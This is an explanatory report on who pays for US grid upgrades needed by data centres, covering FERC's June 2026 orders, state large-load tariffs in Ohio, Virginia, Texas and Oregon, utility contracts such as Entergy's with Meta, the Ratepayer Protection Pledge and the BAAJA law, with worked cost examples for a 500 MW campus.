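NRG also wants developers to bid for space on the grid before the utility expands it. The utility would plan an expansion, developers would make binding offers, and any money left over after paying for the works would reduce other customers' charges. The proceeds "may be partially refunded over time" to the data centres as they pay the ordinary transmission price. If developers bid together, the outcome would no longer depend on who applied first, but bidding would work only where enough developers wanted the same part of the grid.

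Another option is to give the customer who pays for an upgrade something other than money in return. PJM has given power plants that pay for upgrades a right to the capacity those upgrades create. FERC accepted that the plants could also be charged the standard price, since they were buying two separate services. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative suggests a similar right for large loads to draw power from the grid. Other customers would then keep the benefit of both the upgrade payment and the standard price.

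### FirstEnergy's two charges

In June 2026 FirstEnergy, an Ohio-based utility, asked FERC to let utilities charge data centres both for their upgrades and for the existing grid, with no credits. It took the idea from natural gas pipelines, where FERC's default since 1999 has been that customers who need an expansion pay for it separately, so that existing customers don't subsidise it.

A data centre would sign a contract for at least 15 years. It would pay the same price as everyone else for the existing grid, plus an "expansion rate" that repays the full construction cost of its upgrades by the end of the contract. It would also post collateral equal to the amount not yet repaid. When the contract ends, the upgrades would become part of the shared grid.

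Repaying the $400 million in 15 years instead of 40 raises the yearly depreciation from $10 million to about $27 million. With the return and other costs from the earlier example, the campus would owe about $65 million for its upgrades in the first year. Adding $25 million for the existing grid brings the total to about $90 million, more than three times its bill under average pricing. The $65 million expansion charge would fall to about $39 million by the final year. If the campus closed after ten years, it would still owe $133 million, which the collateral would cover.

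FirstEnergy says this isn't charging twice, because the two charges pay for different equipment. The Joint Consumer Advocates agree, and point out that FERC's 1994 policy allowed separate prices for separate lines. They also argue that FERC can change the policy if necessary, since no court has required the ban. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative adds that FERC meant the ban to protect power plants that competed with utilities, whereas a data centre is a customer that utilities are eager to win.

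The comparison with pipelines has limits. A pipeline customer can usually reserve space along a known route, but electricity spreads across the grid, so it is harder to say which equipment serves whom. FirstEnergy's method still needs the "but for" test and makes its result matter more. It also charges the data centre the full cost of an upgrade, even where other customers benefit. In the example, those customers would pay $25 million a year less than before the campus came and would have a stronger grid. FirstEnergy suggests that utilities could divide the expansion charge again each year as new customers connect to the same equipment. That would help with upgrades that come in large units, but households would still pay nothing for the benefit they receive.

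Utility Dive reports that Maven Solutions, a consulting firm that works on the governance of AI infrastructure, objected that the utility would take almost no risk. The contract and collateral would ensure that it was paid even if it built more than the data centre needed. This is a serious concern because utilities earn their profit on what they build. Maven proposes an independent engineering review of each project. Later in June, FERC ordered the six grid operators it regulates to justify or reform how large loads pay for upgrades, according to the law firm White & Case.

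### A common fund for the grid

The Searchlight Institute, a policy think tank, proposes that data-centre companies contribute to a national fund for the grid, the American Grid Infrastructure Fund, instead of paying only for the works at their own sites. Utilities invest roughly $35 billion a year in transmission, far less than the country needs, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. Contributions to the fund would be optional. Contributors would get benefits such as a faster connection, according to Climate Action Now's *Share Searchlight Institute's report on data centers with your federal representatives*.

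Jane Flegal, who wrote the proposal, wants to replace the "one-off deals" that technology companies make with utilities. In Grist's *Data centers are straining the grid* (2026), she warns that these deals could produce a second grid that benefits only the companies. A fund could instead pay for large lines that serve a whole region, which no single data centre would have reason to finance. Latitude Media reports that the GRID Savings Act, a bill from Senator Martin Heinrich, offers a similar exchange to customers with loads above 150 MW, though they would pay for particular upgrades.

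Because companies would be paying for speed, a fund could set its price without a "but for" test, but the payment would then not be tied to the cost that a data centre adds. If the campus joined the fund and the utility still included the $400 million upgrade in the average price, the other customers would pay $20.6 million a year more, unless the fund covered the upgrade. A faster connection also requires spare capacity on the grid. Until the fund's money has built new lines, moving one data centre up the queue may move another back.

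## How do state tariffs and contracts make a data centre pay?

States make a data centre commit money before the utility builds for it, and keep paying if it uses less power than it asked for. Some do this through a large-load tariff, which sets public terms for every customer above a certain size. Elsewhere a utility negotiates a contract with one company and asks the state commission to approve it.

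The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) concludes that the newest tariffs are the strongest legal tool for protecting utilities and their customers from the cost of failed projects. The tariffs offer less protection against the cost of projects that succeed, because most of their terms fix how many megawatts a large-load customer must pay for and for how long, but leave the price per megawatt to the ordinary rate case.

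### What each charge covers

A developer first pays for a study of whether the grid can carry the new demand. AEP Ohio, American Electric Power's Ohio utility, charges $10,000 to $100,000 depending on the size of the request, according to its *Data Center Tariff*. The developer must also own, lease or hold an option on the land. These conditions discourage developers from filing the same project with several utilities, but the fee alone is a weak deterrent because it comes to only $200 per megawatt for a 500 MW campus.

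The customer may also pull out while the utility is building. AEP Ohio's customers sign a letter promising to repay all the construction costs if, before service is due to start, they cancel or delay by more than 12 months. That promise expires when the works are complete, and the service contract then applies.

A customer can also pay for the works outright, through a contribution in aid of construction. This gives other customers the strongest protection from the cost of the equipment it covers, because the utility has no investment of its own to recover from them. It is also the least attractive option for the utility, which earns no return on money it did not invest.

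Where the utility does invest, it relies on a minimum demand charge, under which the customer pays for at least a fixed share of its contracted demand. This protects the utility if the campus opens but uses less power than planned. A long contract keeps the charge in force for years, and an exit fee stops the customer from avoiding it by closing early.

Those promises protect the utility only if the company that makes them can pay, and a developer may sign through a subsidiary that owns little besides the project. Collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, gives the utility something to collect if the customer defaults. Collateral matters most for developers with weak credit.

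None of this prevents data centres from paying too little per megawatt. A separate customer class helps by showing what they pay compared with what they cost. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) shows the result of putting Dominion's biggest and steadiest users into a class of their own. Dominion was earning a return of 6.28% on the assets that serve those users and 20.75% on the assets that serve the businesses left in the old class. For transmission alone, the figures were 3.01% and 22.41%. The regulator has told Dominion to start moving away from the method behind these figures, so they may change, but the wide gap suggests that other large businesses, as well as households, had been supporting the data centres.

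### A 500 MW contract in numbers

Suppose the 500 MW campus from the earlier examples signs a contract on AEP Ohio's terms but draws only 200 MW. The utility bills it for 85% of its contracted demand, or 425 MW. At the earlier transmission price of $54.80 per kilowatt-year, the campus pays $23.3 million a year instead of the $11 million it would pay for 200 MW.

The minimum percentage is lower for small sites. Under AEP Ohio's formula, the minimum is 19.25 MW on a 30 MW contract, or 64%, and it reaches the full 85% only at about 117 MW.

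The contract gives the campus up to four years to grow to full size, then runs for eight more. If the campus closes at the end of year four, it still owes the minimum charge for those eight years, a total of $186 million. The tariff lets the customer leave early by paying a fee of three years' minimum charges, but only after the fifth year at full size. Leaving early saves nothing, because five years of charges plus the three-year fee equal the eight years of charges the customer already owed.

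The $186 million still covers only a little over half the cost of the campus's network upgrades, because the campus pays the average price for the grid. Over those eight years, depreciation, return, taxes and upkeep on the $400 million of upgrades come to about $342 million. If the utility instead set a price that recovered this full cost at 500 MW, the 85% minimum would bring in about $291 million.

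The protection also ends long before customers finish paying for the equipment. Under the table's assumptions, the contract lasts 12 years and the upgrades last 40.

| If the campus closes at the end of | Minimum charges still owed | Cost of upgrades not yet repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | $186 million | $360 million |
| Year 8 | $93 million | $320 million |
| Year 12 | nothing | $280 million |

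After year 12, whoever is still using the grid pays the remaining 70% of the original cost. The first year's bill would be about $40 million.

### Ohio and Virginia

AEP Ohio's tariff took effect in July 2025 and Dominion's equivalent, Rate Schedule GS-5, starts in January 2027. The two are similar in outline.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion (Virginia) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | New data centres of 25 MW or more | Any customer of 25 MW or more whose average use is at least 75% of its peak |
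| Length of contract | Up to 4 years of growth, then 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 years of growth |
| Minimum on a 500 MW contract | 425 MW | 425 MW for transmission and distribution, 300 MW for generation |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit |
| Closing early | Minimum charges for the rest of the term | Minimum charges for the rest of the term |
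| Reducing the contract | Up to 25%, if another customer takes it over | 20% free of charge, and 30% more if another customer takes it over |

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) describes how the Ohio tariff came out of a settlement between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (the state's advocate for households) and others. The previous tariff had a minimum of 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement and proposed an alternative. The Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that this alternative would have shifted more costs onto households, though the Counsel was a party to the settlement and so had an interest in defending it.

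Several of the Ohio terms are meant to prevent gaming. AEP Ohio combines affiliated companies' new sites when calculating the minimum, so a developer can't lower the percentage by splitting a campus into smaller sites. A customer that transfers unneeded capacity must declare that it received no payment beyond certain transfer costs. Without that rule, speculators could reserve grid capacity just to sell it.

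The tariff's main limit is that its minimum charge secures payment only for wires, because AEP Ohio owns no power plants and its customers can buy electricity from competing suppliers. The tariff also exempts data centres that were already connected or under contract, although AEP Ohio's pending rate case could change that.

Virginia goes further because Dominion does own power plants. The 60% minimum for generation applies even to most new customers that buy their electricity from another supplier. The commission reasoned that Dominion must plan and build years ahead for customers who might later switch to its supply. However, the minimum excludes what Dominion spends on capacity in PJM, so customers give no long-term guarantee for the cost that data centres have raised most.

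Virginia's minimum is also less strict than it appears. With three years' notice, a 500 MW customer can give up 100 MW without a fee, which lowers its minimum from 425 MW to 340 MW for wires and from 300 MW to 240 MW for generation. The 14-year term and the collateral apply only to new customers who sign in 2027 or later.

For 500 MW, Dominion's collateral requirement in Virginia is $750 million, compared with about $126 million in Ohio at the example's transmission price, partly because Virginia's also covers generation. But a customer with the best credit would start with only $225 million, and Dominion releases a fourteenth of the collateral each year. After four years, that customer would have $161 million posted, while its remaining minimum charges for transmission alone would be about $233 million, so Dominion is mostly relying on the company's ability to pay. Ohio waives collateral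 for companies with strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the requirement.

Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticises the commission for creating the new class without deciding how to divide the cost of power plants, which it left to Dominion's 2027 rate case. The advocacy group is right that that division matters more for household bills than the length of the contracts. But in the same order, the commission refused to base prices on Dominion's full forecast of data-centre spending. It counted only projects with signed service agreements or with signed or pending construction agreements, which protects customers from paying early for sites that may never open.

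### Virginia's order to charge for connections directly

In July 2026, Virginia's commission considered how to divide among customer classes the roughly $1.5 billion that Dominion had asked to recover through its yearly transmission charge. A lawyer for the commission said at the hearing that there was "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favour of new large loads whichever formula the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

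The order requires new large loads to pay for the substations and lines that connect them directly to the grid, Utility Dive reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists found the cost of this kind of equipment in the prices that customers share. If the campus needs $100 million of connection facilities, other customers no longer have to finance them or bear the risk that the campus closes.

Virginia's commission has not settled how to charge for shared upgrades. TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links* explains that the next case could extend direct payment to some of them, assign their cost to the new class, or leave the rule as it is. The commission also left Dominion and its own staff to propose which equipment qualifies. This definition will matter because a substation built for one campus can later serve a second, and a developer would have reason to argue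 that it was shared from the start.

Amazon opposed mandatory payment, and Google preferred to let large customers pay voluntarily. Dominion and the technology companies also argued that the state should first give the new customer class time to work, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. That argument is weak, since a minimum charge for the class does not stop a utility from charging all customers for a private substation. The technology companies had all promised to pay for their grid works, so they were objecting to being compelled, and to paying without getting a faster connection in return. Microsoft kept the option to appeal, which it had until November to do, as DiGangi (2026) notes in *Microsoft 'preserving its ability' to challenge data center transmission costs decision*.

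### Texas and Oregon

Texas and Oregon began with legislation. Texas Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, covers sites with more than 75 MW of demand. Developers must provide financial security, disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere and show that they control the site, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The legislature set a minimum study fee of $100,000 and left most of the amounts to the state commission.

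The commission softened its March 2026 draft rules before adopting them in September. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) reports that the final rule dropped the draft's non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW campus. It kept the study fee at $100,000 for applicants of any size.

| | Draft, March 2026 | Final rule, September 2026 |
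|---|---|---|
| Fee on contracted demand, for 500 MW | $25 million | None |
| Delay before the utility must report unused capacity | 6 months | 24 months |
| Security when the customer doesn't use its capacity | 20% returned; the rest pays its debts, then lowers others' costs | Pays its debts; the rest returned |

Under the final rule, a developer can hold capacity for two years beyond its schedule and lose only what it already owes, with no added charge for keeping others out. That is an odd choice for a state with so many speculative requests. Utility Dive's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reports that, when the commission voted, Texas had paused new data-centre connections to audit a queue of 474 gigawatts. Record demand on the state's main grid is about 91 gigawatts.

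Texas has been slower to settle who pays for the wider grid. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it was still undecided whether data centres must pay for it directly. The state has traditionally divided transmission costs by demand during four summer peaks, so a large customer that cuts its use then can avoid much of the charge. A separate proposal would make data centres start paying for transmission once the capacity is ready, even if the site has not opened. BTW Media reports that the commission expected to finish that rule by December. This rule could help other customers more than the connection rule, because a late project would no longer hold capacity for free.

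Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 applies to data centres that can use more than 20 MW. It requires the state commission to put them in a separate class, with prices that reflect the cost of serving them. The data centres must also sign contracts with minimum payments for at least ten years, a shorter term than Virginia's. The act covers only investor-owned utilities, so it excludes customer-owned ones such as the Umatilla Electric Cooperative, which supplies Amazon's data centres in the east of the state.

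### Entergy's contract with Meta

In August 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission voted four to one to let the utility Entergy Louisiana build three gas-fired power plants, mainly to supply a Meta data centre in Richland Parish. The plants have a combined capacity of about 2,260 MW and are estimated to cost $3.2 billion. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, and Entergy said Meta's payments would cover the cost of the plants during that time. Other customers share the cost of a related transmission line, which Entergy estimated at $550 million.

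Gas plants usually last 30 years or more. If customers repay the cost of these plants in equal instalments over 30 years, $1.6 billion will still be owed when Meta's contract ends. Meta may well renew, and the plants would still have value if it did not. But if Meta left, other customers would bear the remaining debt and the fuel and maintenance costs, and would depend on Entergy finding a use for about 2,260 MW of ageing gas plant.

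The public can't check how well the contract protects them before that. Entergy filed the main commercial terms confidentially, including the price, the minimum payments and what Meta would owe if it left early. The commission's staff could read them, and so could parties to the case who signed a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else has to rely on Entergy's description and the commission's judgement.

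In October 2025 Meta sold 80% of the data-centre project to funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, and agreed to lease the buildings back. The first lease lasts four years, with options to extend, so Meta could leave the site early. The 15-year electricity contract would still apply, and Meta has guaranteed the buildings' value to the investors. But the option to leave makes the strength of Meta's commitment to Entergy more important than it appeared when the commission voted, and most of Entergy's customers can't see what Meta has promised the utility.

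### When the contract ends before the equipment wears out

The mismatch in Louisiana is the same as in the 500 MW example. Longer contracts narrow it but don't eliminate it. Virginia's 14-year contracts would leave $260 million of the $400 million unpaid, compared with $280 million under Ohio's 12-year contracts.

Customers won't necessarily lose the whole amount. A campus that stays keeps paying, and in Ohio the contract continues after the first term until one side gives three years' notice. If the campus leaves, a new customer may want the same lines, and a growing region could absorb the spare capacity within a few years.

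If demand for AI computing fell sharply, many data centres could leave at once. Contracts signed in the same few years would expire together, and no new data centres would take over the capacity. Some of the companies behind the guarantees might also be in financial trouble. A bank's letter of credit would then be more reliable than a promise from the developer's parent company, but it would still cover only the minimum charges.

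States can close the gap by making the data centre pay for the equipment sooner. Virginia's order does this for direct connections. For shared lines and power plants, the utility could recover the full cost before the contract ends, as FirstEnergy has proposed for transmission.

### What confidential prices can hide

A monopoly utility can offer a large customer a discount and recover the difference from everyone else. If it secretly charges the 500 MW campus $45 per kilowatt-year for transmission instead of $54.80, the campus saves $4.9 million a year. Other customers see only a slightly higher price in the next rate case and can't trace it to the discount. Martin and Peskoe argue that regulators often approve such contracts in brief orders, without showing that other customers are protected.

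Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some contract details private, since those details could reveal their costs and plans to competitors. But utilities usually withhold more than this justifies. A commission could publish the minimum revenue, the collateral and the amount that will remain unpaid at the end of the contract without revealing how the company runs its site.

Public tariffs can also contain hidden subsidies. Dominion has two price schedules that let large customers pay the wholesale market rate for electricity instead of the cost of Dominion's own plants. This helps everyone as long as Dominion has to buy that much power in the market anyway. If participating customers use more than that, and the market price falls below the standard rate, other customers make up the difference. Virginia's commission and the parties before it could identify this risk because the schedules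 were public. The commission told Dominion to limit participation to the amount of power it buys in the market and to report the total each year.

### Do strict terms drive projects elsewhere?

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data-centre requests in central Ohio in 2023 because the local grid was full. It had about 30,000 MW of requests by the time its tariff took effect, and soon afterwards it reported that the total had fallen to about 13,000 MW.

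Supporters of such tariffs treat this as proof that the missing projects were speculative, while a critic could say that Ohio lost 17,000 MW of investment. Nobody has published where those projects went, so the fall alone doesn't show which view is right. Speculation is the more likely explanation for much of it, because applicants had to pay for a study and show that they controlled the land, and $100,000 would not stop a company that was ready to build. But some serious developers may have preferred a utility with easier terms, since they knew that a contract of up to 12 years came next.

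The terms cost little relative to the project. A 500 MW campus costs several billion dollars before the operator buys any servers. If a bank charges 1% a year for a letter of credit, Virginia's full collateral of $750 million would cost the developer $7.5 million in the first year. A company that uses its full 500 MW, as it expects to, would pay nothing extra because of a 425 MW minimum. For most operators, waiting an extra year for power would cost far more than these terms.

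Smaller developers have more reason to leave because they pay more for credit and don't qualify for the waivers. Strict terms may therefore favour the largest technology companies over newcomers whose projects are just as real. That would harm competition, but removing the collateral would pass the risk to other customers, who have no share in the profits.

If a data-centre project moves from Ohio to another state in PJM, Ohio's customers avoid paying for its local upgrades, but its demand still raises the price of capacity across the region, including in Ohio. The state with the weaker tariff gets the investment, while customers in both states pay part of the cost. This gives states a reason to undercut one another, which is one argument for a federal minimum.

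Martucci (2026) writes in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that utilities' profit model, changing state policies and public opposition to data centres complicate efforts to remove speculative projects.

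## What do FERC, Congress and the White House require?

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which requires utilities to charge data centres more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. The other main federal measures are less binding. FERC has told six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, but it is still considering their replies. Seven technology companies have promised to pay for the power and grid works their data centres need, but the promise is voluntary.

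| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who is covered | What they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department proposal, October 2025 | Not adopted as a national rule | Large loads joining the transmission grid | 100% of the network upgrades assigned to them |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | Voluntary | Seven technology companies | All the new power and grid upgrades they need |
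| FERC's six orders, June 2026 | Preliminary | Loads of 50 MW or more (suggested) | A guaranteed minimum if they use less than planned |
| BAAJA | Law | Data centres | Higher transmission charges |
| GRID Savings Act | Senate bill | Loads of 150 MW or more | Connection facilities in full; network upgrades, with credits |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | House bill | Loads of 100 MW or more | The full cost of their upgrades, where a state agrees |

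### The Energy Department's 100% proposal

Energy Secretary Chris Wright began the federal process on 23 October 2025 by sending FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments before anyone drafts a rule. The Energy Department can propose rules to FERC, but only FERC can adopt them.

Wright wanted standard procedures and contracts for connecting large loads to the transmission grid. A large load would pay for 100% of the network upgrades assigned to it, so the 500 MW campus in the earlier example would put up the whole $400 million. But the department also asked whether the campus should get the money back through credits on its transmission bills, so the proposal left open who would bear the cost in the end.

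Engineers would also study large loads together with power plants. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, cites the department's reasoning that a data centre and a new plant at the same point on the grid may need fewer upgrades together than separately. If the plant's output goes straight to the data centre, less power has to cross the rest of the grid.

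In April 2026 FERC agreed that there was an "urgent need for thoughtful reforms". Two months later it opened a separate case for each of the six grid operators it regulates, instead of adopting the department's proposal as a national rule.

### FERC's orders to six grid operators

In each of its six show cause orders of 18 June 2026, FERC finds that a grid operator's tariff appears to be unjust and unreasonable because it lacks certain rules for large loads. The operator and its utilities must defend the tariff or explain what would fix it within 60 days. No charges change until FERC makes a final decision.

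FERC strongly encouraged the operators to propose their own changes. This gives them more control, because FERC must accept a proposal if its terms are reasonable, even if it would have preferred different ones. In a case FERC opens itself, it can write the new rule once it has found the old one unlawful. David LaCerte, one of FERC's five commissioners, said it would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this "a statement of duty", not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

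The PJM order shows why FERC saw a need for special rules. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. One of its utilities, AES Ohio, forecast that new demand would nearly triple its peak by 2032.

FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Data centres that share a connection with a power plant come under separate rules. FERC doesn't intend to impose one framework on every region, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

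The orders don't apply in most of Texas, or in the Southeast and other areas where utilities run their own grids. FERC also told the grid operators to avoid disrupting existing deals and to give companies time to finish contracts that were nearly complete. Many of the data centres now under construction may therefore never come under the new rules.

### How far FERC's authority reaches

FERC bases its authority on the engineering study a utility carries out before serving a new large load. The study determines which network upgrades the grid needs, and their cost becomes part of the transmission prices that FERC regulates. Because the study directly affects those prices, FERC concludes that it alone can decide whether the rules for the study are fair.

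States still decide where a data centre can be built, which companies may sell it electricity, and on what terms. FERC was cautious about other aspects of connecting large loads, saying it did not need to settle its authority over them. It has long regulated transmission service, while states have usually handled the connection of retail customers.

Under the narrower claim, FERC's requirements usually fall on a utility, not on the data centre. Most data centres buy electricity at retail, and a utility, which FERC calls the Eligible Customer, arranges transmission service for them. A data centre can be the Eligible Customer only where state law or the transmission owner allows it to buy transmission separately from its electricity.

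### Publishing the cost of upgrades

A state commission can't charge a data centre for grid upgrades unless it knows which ones the data centre caused. The chair of Iowa's commission told federal and state regulators in February 2026 that without this information "we can't assign the cost to the causer".

PJM already publishes the cost, status and main purpose of its transmission projects. But the stated purpose may simply be growth in demand, which could mean a data centre or a new suburb. FERC's order would have PJM and its utilities publish three kinds of information in one searchable place:

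- the total demand of proposed large loads in each pricing zone
- the upgrades that each request for service requires, by type of equipment
- the estimated cost of those upgrades

A public database would make it easier to produce and check estimates like the one the Union of Concerned Scientists made by searching utilities' filings. FERC is concerned only with projects that utilities plan locally, because regional projects already face additional planning requirements.

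The Energy Department wants PJM to go further and track what happens to each project. In an October 2026 filing, it said that knowing whether a project had opened, shrunk or been cancelled could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible, as Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. Tracking would also supply information missing from FERC's list, which shows what utilities plan to build for data centres but not whether the data centres open.

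### Cost recovery agreements

FERC's main protection against stranded costs is the cost recovery agreement, a contract that guarantees a minimum payment towards the transmission works built for a large load. The grid operator, the utility that owns the lines, and the Eligible Customer would sign it.

Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes the last of these as the large load customer, but FERC declined to find that the data centre itself must sign, though it asked whether a contract with the data centre could replace one with the utility. If only the utility signs, it has to collect the money from the data centre under a state tariff or contract, or its other customers will pay.

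State tariffs alone can't protect everyone who pays for transmission lines, because other utilities may use the same lines and share their cost. Buckeye, which buys transmission service in Ohio, told FERC that retail tariffs don't protect these wholesale customers. FERC therefore expects the owner of the lines to subtract any payments under the agreement from the revenue it collects from other customers, since it could otherwise recover the same cost twice.

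FERC's preliminary view is that the minimum should depend on how many megawatts of service the utility requested for the large load. The 500 MW campus shows how this might work. Before it applied, other customers paid $500 million a year for the grid. The table assumes that the utility has built the $400 million of upgrades and that the minimum equals the average transmission price for all 500 MW, or $27.4 million a year.

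| Campus's actual demand | Others pay without an agreement | Others pay with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | $548 million | $520.6 million |
| 250 MW | $533.9 million | $520.6 million |
| 500 MW | $520.6 million | $520.6 million |

The agreement leaves other customers no worse off than if the campus had opened at full size. But $20.6 million in costs would still shift to them under the agreement, as it would at full size, because the average price doesn't cover the cost of the campus's upgrades.

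FERC's order could also support a stricter minimum, because it states that the payment should be commensurate with the cost of the service, including any upgrades. If the utility had to cover the upgrades' full yearly cost of $48 million when the campus failed to open, other customers would again pay $500 million. FERC has not yet settled how to set the minimum, which is the most important number in the agreement, and has asked for further proposals.

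FERC has not settled the amount of security either. It wants enough to cover what the utility would owe, and would let the utility count collateral that the data centre has already posted under a state tariff, so that the developer isn't charged twice for the same risk.

FERC has already approved similar contracts one at a time. In November 2025 it accepted an agreement between Amazon and PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, and in March 2026 it accepted five between Commonwealth Edison in Illinois and data-centre developers. It also rejected a Duke Energy agreement in 2025 because it thought the deal would shift costs. Orrick reports that the contracts' initial terms often last ten years. In the example, $300 million of the $400 million would still be unpaid after ten years.

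Commissioner Judy Chang has warned that individually negotiated contracts may not protect customers well enough. A standard agreement would help, since a utility eager to win a data centre has little reason to bargain hard for neighbouring utilities' customers. FERC also found that utilities should file with it any contract that guarantees payments towards their transmission revenue, which would give regulators and consumer advocates a chance to challenge the contract.

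### What the orders leave undecided

On 17 July 2026, consumer advocates from five states told FERC that its PJM order fails to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The example supports their claim, because other customers still pay more if a campus opens at full size and its upgrades are expensive. The agreement matters when a campus uses less power than planned.

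It was practical for FERC to start with missing demand, because a contract states how many megawatts a utility has requested, which makes a shortfall easy to measure. Deciding what share of an upgrade to attribute to a data centre that does open requires the "but for" test or something like it. Still, FERC wants the agreements to help make Eligible Customers "ultimately responsible" for the cost of serving large loads, including any upgrades, and a minimum based on the average price would not achieve that.

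The order also leaves regional cost-sharing formulas as they are. Kansas's state commission had told FERC that the state's own large-load tariff couldn't protect customers if a region built lines for data centres that never came.

Maryland's ratepayer advocate has argued in a complaint to FERC that PJM makes ratepayers fund transmission projects that serve data centres and don't benefit those ratepayers. State lawmakers support the complaint, according to Howland's *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC* (2026). If FERC agreed, its decision could have a larger effect than a cost recovery agreement, because PJM's cost-sharing formula applies whether or not a data centre opens.

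### The grid operators' replies

The orders set a deadline of 17 August but let operators ask for up to 90 more days to prepare their own proposals. The main proposals arrived on 16 November, about when a full extension would have ended.

PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The proposal follows the Energy Department's idea that planning for the two together may reduce the upgrades they need. But FERC had said that a large-load study should take 60 to 90 days. A longer joint review could still save time if it avoids repeated studies, though a developer whose site needs no upgrades would wait longer for the same answer.

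Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, letting large loads bring their own capacity, and publishing costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes five separate sets of reforms. Some variation makes sense because regions differ in their markets and spare capacity, but it complicates matters for developers. One source in Allsup's *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (2026) calls the complexity "kind of wild".

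FERC may not accept everything the operators have filed. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan for large loads, partly because the plan appeared discriminatory, according to Howland.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. It contains five promises.

| Subject | What the companies promise | What the pledge leaves open |
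|---|---|---|
| Power supply | To build, bring or buy new generation for their new demand and pay its full cost | How soon the new supply must be ready |
| Grid upgrades | To pay for all the new delivery infrastructure their data centres require | Whether they may get the money back through credits |
| Unused power | To negotiate separate rates and pay for what utilities build for them, even if they don't use it | How long they must keep paying |
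| Local jobs | To hire locally and set up training programmes | How many people, and how much money |
| Reliability | To work with grid operators and offer backup generators during shortages "whenever possible" | Who decides when it is possible |

The second promise goes further than FERC's orders because it covers network upgrades as well as connection facilities, and it applies when a data centre opens as planned. The campus would pay the full $48 million a year for its upgrades, and other customers' total would stay at $500 million. But the pledge refers to "adequate network upgrade costs", and a company could argue that an adequate amount is less than the full cost.

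The pledge names no regulator to enforce it and sets no penalty for breaking it. TechRadar's *Families, farmers and small businesses should not be forced to cover the costs of new power generation* notes that the pledge gives little detail on what the companies would pay for. The pledge also covers only its signatories. Many data centres belong to specialist developers who lease them to technology companies, and the pledge doesn't specify whether a signatory is responsible for its landlord's grid connection.

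In practice, a promise becomes enforceable when a company signs a contract or takes service under a tariff that contains the same obligation. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* describes the new utility tariffs for data centres as essentially binding versions of the pledge. That description fits the promise to pay for unused power, which minimum demand charges enforce. It fits the promise to pay for network upgrades less well, because a customer on AEP Ohio's terms pays the average price for the grid, even if its own upgrades cost more.

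The governors of 23 states, all Republicans, have also signed an addendum promising to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions. The governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas signed, but Virginia's did not. Governors can propose laws and, in many states, appoint utility commissioners, but they usually can't set electricity prices.

Amazon and Google resisted mandatory payment in Virginia within months of signing the pledge. That doesn't break the pledge, but it suggests why the difference between a promise and a rule matters. Without a rule, households depend on each company's own view of what it owes.

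### What BAAJA changes

Most of BAAJA concerns permits and environmental review. Its sponsors were two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse. They released the bill on 30 September 2026, and Trump signed it about two months later, as Portuondo (2026) reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*.

In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) analysed its large-load provision a month before the signing. They work for the consultancy Grid Strategies, and the funder Arnold Ventures supported their paper. The version they studied required utilities to charge data centres more for transmission service and use the extra revenue to reduce other customers' transmission charges, which they call a major shift in federal pricing policy.

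Unlike earlier proposals, which eventually return a data centre's payment through credits, BAAJA directs the additional payment to other customers. BAAJA also applies to data centres that open and operate as planned, a case that FERC's cost recovery agreements do little to address.

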